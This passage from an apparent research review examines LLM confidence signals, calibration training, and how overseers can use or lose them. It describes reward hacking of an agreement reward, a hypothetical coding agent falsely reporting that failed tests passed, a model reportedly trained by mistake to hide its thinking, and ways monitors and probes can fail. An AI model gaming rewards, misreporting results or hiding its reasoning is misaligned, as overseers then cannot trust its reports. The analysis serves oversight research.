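Ma and colleagues also found that a separate classifier predicted the GRPO model's errors poorly, and they take this as a sign that RLVR distorts internal representations. But the classifier used statistics of the generated tokens, not the model's activations, so its failure is weak evidence about those representations.

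### Agreement as a target

A model's right-or-wrong results are a noisy guide to confidence, because one response to a 60% question gives a result of either 0 or 1. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, instead used the spread of repeated answers as the target. Their method has three stages:

1. Sample several answers to each question, convert them into vectors that represent their meaning, and calculate an entropy that is high when the vectors point in different directions.
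2. Convert this entropy into a chance of error with Platt scaling, which fits the formula sigmoid(A × entropy + B) to answers already marked right or wrong.
3. Train the model with GRPO to state that chance for an answer it has already given. The reward falls with the distance from the target.

On trivia and search questions, entropy training lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 0.42 to 0.072. A model trained on a Brier reward had an ECE of 0.157, though it ranked answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.834 against 0.815. On grade-school mathematics, which neither model had trained on, the entropy-trained model had an ECE of 0.03 and the Brier-trained model 0.33. Their AUROCs were practically equal there, at 0.67, so the difference in ECE comes from the general level of confidence they stated.

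Answer entropy cannot detect errors that a model repeats every time, and this training also has that limitation. The target for such an error is the average error rate across all unanimous answers.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, address the blind spot directly. Their method, CSR, doesn't require the model to state its confidence. It adds a second reward to the one for correctness. For a right answer, this reward is the share of other samples that agree with it, and for a wrong answer, the share that disagree. Wrong answers that repeat each other therefore receive less reward than scattered ones. After training, they measure confidence by semantic entropy over 16 samples.

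For Llama 3.1-8B, semantic entropy's AUROC on the type of question used in training rose from 0.71 to 0.91, and ECE fell from 0.29 to 0.10. Averaged over these questions and three other datasets, AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83. Four other measures of agreement, none used in training, also improved in nearly every comparison, so the training changed the answers rather than merely exploiting one formula. Unlike rewards for certainty alone, CSR makes answers more alike only if the checker accepts them.

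CSR is also vulnerable to reward hacking. Training on the agreement reward alone reduced the model's accuracy to about 3%, because wrong answers earn that reward in full if they all differ. Even the combined reward can favor errors. Suppose one of eight samples is right and the other seven are wrong in different ways. The right answer earns 1 for correctness and nothing for agreement, while each wrong answer earns the full weight of the agreement reward. Yu and colleagues raised that weight from 0.8 to 1.2 during training, so by the end each wrong answer would earn more than the right one. This may be one reason the Llama model's accuracy on its training task rose only to 27%, compared with 31% under the correctness reward.

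### What kind of signal results

Stated confidence trained in this way is a signal in Maynard Smith's sense, since training has shaped it for its effect on a reader. The penalty for inaccurate reports keeps it accurate, much as the risk of injury in a fight with a stronger rival keeps a weak animal from bluffing. But the penalty applies only during training. After release, the model's reports stay accurate only as far as what it learned carries over to new questions.

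CSR's agreement is harder to classify. It is still a by-product of answering, because nobody asks the model for a report, but training has deliberately shaped it.

The honesty of any such signal also depends on the checker. If a checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a model earns the most reward by reporting 56% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.56), because the reward depends on the checker's verdict and not on the truth. Random mistakes like these do little harm, but a checker that systematically accepts plausible invented citations would train a model to be sure of them. Damani and colleagues' checker for document questions required an exact match with the reference answer, so their model also had to learn to doubt right answers that were worded unusually.

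Even when a model has been trained to report its confidence, the probabilities it gives to other confidence values remain an involuntary signal of uncertainty. When it writes "0.9", it has also given some probability to "0.7" and "0.8". Fan and colleagues replaced the written number with the average over these possibilities, without retraining. On mathematics, the AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for a model trained only for correctness and from 0.83 to 0.85 for an RLCR model. The correctness-trained model thus had about as much information for ranking its answers as the RLCR model, but lost more of it by writing a single number.

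Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and trains their probabilities directly. It takes their relative probability as the model's confidence. On code problems, CREDO gave 932 distinct thresholds for deciding which answers to accept, while DCPO gave 10, and half of all answers shared DCPO's highest confidence value.

### Transfer to new domains

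Three studies measured ECE both on the kind of task used in training and on another kind:

| Study | Comparison | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Document questions → six other datasets | 0.37 → 0.46 | 0.03 → 0.21 | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | Mathematics → general questions | 0.32 → 0.52 | 0.14 → 0.31 | 0.12 → 0.32 |
| Fan and colleagues | Code problems, trained on code → trained on mathematics | 0.18 → 0.32 | 0.08 → 0.23 | 0.15 → 0.33 |
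| Fan and colleagues | Mathematics, trained on mathematics → trained on code | 0.20 → 0.34 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.22 → 0.21 |

Confidence rewards usually leave a model better calibrated in a new domain than training for correctness does, but the model loses most of the precision it had in its training domain. An overseer who relied on RLCR's calibration error of 0.03 would face an error seven times as large on other questions, and nothing in the reports would show it. The last row is an exception, so transfer may depend on the direction. Similarly, *CalibraRL* (2026) trained models on each of three sets of factual questions and found that performance on the other two depended on the pairing.

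The ranking held up better in two of the three studies. RLCR's AUROC fell only from 0.69 to 0.68 in Damani and colleagues' study and from 0.82 to 0.79 on Fan and colleagues' code problems, but it fell from 0.82 to 0.69 in Wang and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues also found a likely reason for the poor calibration. Between two mathematics benchmarks, their RLCR model's accuracy dropped by 39.1% but its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%. A model that hardly lowers its confidence on harder questions will be overconfident when questions are harder than those it trained on.

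Internal signals have the same problem. Kale found that confidence information in activations did not transfer reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) describes a separately trained companion that estimates a model's confidence. The companion transferred well from mathematics to factual questions, but less consistently to models trained for many steps with RLCR.

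### Answers that nobody can check

A proper scoring rule gives no incentive on questions whose answers can't be checked during training, such as whether a historical interpretation is sound or a business plan will work. Developers can train on checkable questions and hope that calibration carries over, but the tests of transfer all used questions with known answers, because measuring calibration requires them. Developers can check predictions once the outcome is known, but many other questions will never have an outcome that settles them.

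Agreement among a model's own answers can be measured on any question, even one with no known answer. In Jenane and colleagues' method, only the second stage, which converts entropy to a chance of error, needs marked answers, so developers could run the third stage on open questions. The conversion would still be based on checkable questions, however. If unanimous answers to trivia questions are right 85% of the time, the model would learn to state 85% confidence in any unanimous answer, even in a field where popular misconceptions make unanimous errors far more common.

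Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, instead train models to be faithfully calibrated, meaning that the confidence a model states for each sentence matches how consistently it makes that claim across samples, whether or not the claim is true. Their reward also includes correctness, to preserve accuracy, but an overseer can check faithfulness without knowing the correct answers. A model that always gives the same wrong answer with near-certainty would pass this check.

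## What overseers can infer from these signals

An overseer may be a user, a company that deploys a model or an outside auditor, and can rarely check every answer. Uncertainty signals could show which answers are safe to leave unchecked. With token entropy, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The entropy of the answer is low.
2. So the model is sure of the answer.
3. So the answer is probably right.
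4. So nobody needs to check it.

### Where each step can fail

Low entropy doesn't always mean the model is confident. RLVR can sharpen probabilities on questions the model can't answer, the answer token becomes almost certain once the trace has stated its conclusion, and predictable filler lowers the average entropy. Further training can also make an old probe misleading. An overseer can often correct these problems by measuring at another point, setting a new threshold or refitting the probe.

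A model can also be confident and wrong. If it answers "Sydney" every time it is asked for the capital of Australia, measuring its confidence more accurately doesn't help, because its confidence really is high. The overseer needs information from outside the model, such as a document, a person or a second model that tends to make different errors.

Whether to check an answer that is probably right depends on the stakes. Suppose a check costs $5, an undetected error costs $1,000, and low-entropy answers are right 98% of the time. Skipping the check costs $20 on average (0.02 × $1,000), so the overseer should check even these answers. Skipping it saves money only if the chance of error is below 0.5%.

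People also respond to the confidence they see. *Position*, a paper on uncertainty as a strategic signal, treats displaying uncertainty as a repeated game in which users learn when to accept an answer and when to verify it. In a pilot study with 180 participants, a display designed this way led people to verify answers more often and to accept far fewer wrong ones without checking.

### A model that is sure of the truth and says something else

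The four steps also assume that the model's answer matches what its network represents as true. Suppose a coding agent that was rewarded in training for reporting success reads a log showing that its tests failed, then writes "All tests passed." It may give those words a probability near 1, repeat them in every sample and produce them after a short trace. All the output signals indicate certainty. In a sense they are accurate, because the agent has no doubt about the test results or what to write, but they can be the same when a model lies as when it tells the truth.

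This agent's outputs look the same as those of an agent that has misread the log and makes the same honest mistake every time, but the two may differ internally. Fel and colleagues cite evidence that models can encode a correct answer while generating an incorrect one, so a probe trained to separate true statements from false ones might detect the lie. A correctness probe is a less obvious choice because it is usually trained on honest attempts, in which wrong answers often come from missing knowledge, while a lying model has the knowledge it needs. An overseer worried about deception therefore needs a detector tested on deception. Reading the trace may also help, since a plan to mislead can appear there.

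### Choosing which answers to check

Mason and Anand ran the most direct test of entropy's practical value by giving an overseer a limited number of checks. They counted a response as right if it correctly answered an answerable question or declined an unanswerable one. Without checks, 75.8% of responses were right. The overseer then checked the 10, 20 or 30% of responses that looked most suspect, and when a check found an invented answer, the system replaced it with an abstention.

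The table adds two columns for comparison, for random checks and for perfect selection. Both assume that checking a wrong response always corrects it.

| Share checked | Random | By length | By entropy | Entropy plus citation lookup | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78.2% | 79.2% | 81.7% | 81.1% | 85.8% |
| 20% | 80.6% | 82.8% | 86.7% | 87.7% | 95.8% |
| 30% | 83.1% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 91.8% | 100% |

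Overseers could use entropy to choose which responses to check, but not to assume that the rest were correct. Entropy beat length by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points, and exporting it added about 2.4% to the cost of running the model. With a budget to check 30% of responses, about half of the checks found an error, twice as many as random checks would have. The remaining errors, 9.8% of all responses, were all among the 70% that nobody had checked, so about one in seven of the responses that passed as safe was wrong.

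These results also depend on how common errors are. Half of Mason and Anand's questions had no correct answer, which is unusual in practice. At the 30% budget, the entropy rule caught about 60% of the errors and flagged about 21% of the right responses. Applied to a model that was wrong only 5% of the time, the same rule would flag 22 or 23 responses in every 100, and only about one in eight of those would be wrong. Correcting those three errors would raise accuracy from 95% to 98%. Mason and Anand advise resetting the threshold on data from the domain where the overseer will use the rule.

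An overseer who can read the trace can also use its wording to judge the answer. *SELFDOUBT* scores a trace by the ratio of hedges to places where the model explicitly checks its work. Althoubi's study of hedging did not test this ratio. Across seven models and three benchmarks, traces with no hedges led to right answers 96% of the time. A system that accepted all of those traces and used the full score to judge the rest accepted 71% of questions, with 90% accuracy on them. The method needs no labeled answers from the task. However, even the 4% error rate for traces with no hedges is eight times what the overseer with the $5 checks could tolerate.

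### Why a good ranking may not improve a vote

A signal that finds suspect answers can also be used to weight votes, so that confident samples count for more. In Althoubi's 280 tests, this weighting never reliably beat a plain majority vote. Five tests looked significant before he corrected for the number of tests, but about 14 would by chance. The weighted and plain votes agreed in 98.5% of cases, and when they disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. On the largest benchmark, the average gain from weighting was 0.15 percentage points.

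An overseer deciding which answers to check compares confidence across different questions, while a confidence-weighted vote compares it among answers to the same question. Suppose half of the questions are easy, and the model always answers them correctly with a confidence of 0.9. It answers the other half correctly 50% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 whether it is right or wrong. The AUROC over all the answers is 0.83, and an overseer who checks the low-confidence half will find every error. But all the answers to any one question have the same confidence, so weighting the votes by confidence doesn't change the result.

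Even when confidence varies between samples for the same question, it has to vary a lot to overturn a majority. If five samples give the answer 42 and three give 36, then 36 wins a confidence-weighted vote only if the average confidence of the three is more than 5/3 that of the five, so 0.9 for the three and 0.6 for the five would not be enough.

Weighting can also help only when some samples are right but fewer than half are. Althoubi compared Qwen3 with reasoning on and off. Fewer than half of the samples were right on an average of 37% of problems without reasoning and 14% with it, so reasoning left fewer problems that better voting could fix. He tested only weighting, so we don't know whether discarding all but the most confident traces, as Li and colleagues did with their GRPO model, works more reliably.

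### Moving a threshold to another model

Althoubi also tested whether an overseer could fit a "selector", his formula combining six signals, on one family of models and use it on another. In five of six transfers between families, the selector's AUROC was between 0.806 and 0.864, compared with 0.819 to 0.870 for selectors used on the family they were fitted on. In the sixth, from Gemma-3 to Qwen3, it was 0.728.

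Calibration transferred much less well. A selector fitted to Gemma-3 had an expected calibration error of 0.343 on Olmo-3, compared with 0.097 for Olmo-3's own selector. An overseer could still use the Gemma-3 selector to decide which Olmo-3 answers to check first, but a rule such as "accept anything above 90%" would be unsafe.

Combining the signals didn't make them transfer better to new benchmarks. On the four that Althoubi had not used for fitting, the selector that combined them did no better, on average, than agreement among samples alone.

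### Which signals outsiders can see

Outsiders can use only the signals that a provider returns, and leading providers now return less than they used to. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out the temperature setting and the settings that request token probabilities. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 still returned the probabilities of the chosen tokens, but that requests for several alternatives per token often failed. In the Google forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned token probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not. A reply confirmed that the omission was intentional for the Gemini 3 series. The thread doesn't cover Gemini 4.

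Most of these providers also withhold the reasoning trace:

- OpenAI doesn't return the text of the trace but reports how many tokens it contained.
- Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw trace. A different model writes a summary, which newer Claude models leave out unless the developer asks for it. Customers pay for the full trace, so their bill is a better guide to its length than the summary is.
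- Google's *Gemini が考えています* ("Gemini is thinking"), a guide to the 2.5 and 3 series, describes an encrypted record of the reasoning with an optional summary.
- DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes an interface that returns the trace as readable text.

Several providers send developers an encrypted copy of the trace, which the developer's software passes back so the model can continue its work. SpaceXSI's *Model Capabilities* describes this for Grok 4.7, and *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains the practice in more detail. An auditor may therefore have the whole trace but be unable to read any of it.

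The secrecy is partly commercial. Anthropic now rejects encrypted reasoning if a developer sends it back with the surrounding messages altered. It says such alterations are a common technique for illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's outputs. Some customers may be able to negotiate access, since AWS's *Extended thinking* tells those who want the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact their account team.

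These limits don't apply to models with published weights. *what is reasoning* shows that the trace of OpenAI's gpt-oss is ordinary text between markers, and anyone who runs such a model can also record its probabilities and activations.

| Signal | What an auditor needs | GPT-6.2 through OpenAI's interface | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | No | Yes |
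| Answer entropy | Repeated samples | Yes, but at a temperature the auditor can't set | Yes |
| Trace length | Token count | Yes | Yes |
| Hedges and checks | Text of the trace | No | Yes |
| Probe readout | Activations | No | Yes |
| Effects of training | Versions from before and after each stage | No | Only if the developer published them |

An outside auditor of GPT-6.2 can still use trace length and, with repeated sampling, answer entropy. The more serious loss is the ability to find out why a signal has changed. If answers become more uniform from one version to the next, the auditor can't tell whether the model has learned more or merely guesses more consistently without marking the answers. GPT-6.2 also rejects requests to switch reasoning off, so the auditor can't make the kind of comparison that Althoubi made with Qwen3.

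Mason and Anand describe an intermediate option, in which a provider releases only a summary score such as "this output is risky". Users could then decide what to check, but auditors couldn't verify the score. If the provider releases only text, users have to trust the provider's claims about how reliable the model's answers are.

### Keeping signals out of training

Developers can see every signal, so they must decide which ones to use in training. One proposal is to reserve some signals for monitoring and never reward them. The best-known version concerns reasoning traces. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025) argued that readable traces give overseers a valuable but fragile way to spot when a model intends to misbehave, and urged developers to consider how their training decisions affect it. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI (*Monitoring Monitorability*,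 2025) found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning at the scale they studied did not materially reduce monitorability. Both papers are about misbehavior, but the same reasoning applies to signals of doubt.

Developers can protect some signals from training more easily than others. They can't keep token entropy out of training, because RLVR changes the probabilities used to calculate it. They can leave a probe's score out of the reward, though training on outputs may still change the activations. Indirect selection is harder to avoid. If a team trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best probe readings, it has selected for those readings without putting them in a reward. This selection pressure is much weaker than that of thousands of training updates, but the probe is no longer an independent check on the released model.

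Hiding reasoning traces from users may help keep them informative. Users don't complain about text they never see, so the developer has less reason to train the trace to read well. At Anthropic, a separate model writes the summary that users read, so the company can improve the summary without changing the trace. But hiding the trace also prevents outsiders from checking whether it is still informative.

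The proposal's drawback is that developers would give up training methods that work. Probe rewards helped Prasad and colleagues cut hallucinations by more than half, and certainty rewards can temporarily raise accuracy without an answer key. Fel and colleagues also argue that outputs alone can't specify everything a developer wants. In their example, a model that screens job applicants may recognize an applicant's gender but shouldn't base its score on it. An outside judge can see that a résumé mentions gender, but only the model's computation shows whether the score depends on it.

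One paper proposes keeping gradients from flowing through the probe's score and refitting the probe afterwards, so that training doesn't spoil the monitor. This worked in most of its experiments, which is a good argument against a blanket ban on training on these signals. It is a weaker argument for training on every signal, because the experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the paper acknowledges that other ways of evading a probe may appear at larger scales.

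A developer could train on some probes and hold out others, but two probes that read the same direction in the activations will both fail when that direction changes. A different kind of signal is a better one to hold out. For example, if the reward uses a probe, the developer could hold out agreement among samples.

Published accounts describe only part of what laboratories do. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, released in 2026, describes repeated requests from a model for the company to verify its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. An overseer would want the same check on the model's confidence in its answers, which the passage does not cover. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Fable*, a critical blog post, the Fable 5 card also admits that a training mistake taught the model, to a small extent, to hide its thinking. If so, a developer can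 damage a signal without deciding to train on it, and a policy of not training on traces needs tests to confirm that the training run followed it.

### Checks an overseer can run

After each stage of training, a developer can test the old probe and a refitted one on the same graded answers. The test needs enough answers to detect a change. With 200 right and 200 wrong answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.02, so a drop of 0.03 between two versions could easily be due to chance. Entropy and trace length need the same test, and a new threshold if they still separate right answers from wrong ones.

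The test questions should include the cases where each signal is known to fail. For entropy, these are popular misconceptions, invented citations and questions the model should decline. The overseer should calculate a separate AUROC for each of these groups, and for new subjects, answer formats and difficulty levels.

Comparing signals that training has affected differently can reveal a change before anyone has graded new answers. Suppose the share of answers with low entropy but a poor score on a probe that no reward has used rises from 3% to 12% over a stage of training. Either at least one signal has changed its meaning, or the model has become overconfident in a way that the probe still detects. Grading a sample of those answers would show which. Agreement between the signals is less informative, since both can indicate certainty when the model holds a misconception.

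Outsiders can make a cruder comparison by asking a model from another developer the same questions. Tan and colleagues found that different models often don't make the same consistent errors, so a disagreement can expose a mistake that repeated sampling from one model would miss.

Overseers should check a random sample of the answers that a signal marks as safe, whichever signal they use. If 1% of those answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a sample of 300 would be about 5%, so finding none is good evidence that the error rate is below 1%. This check doesn't depend on why the signal was low, so it can catch sharpened guesses, repeated misconceptions and deliberate falsehoods, as long as the person checking can find out the right answer.
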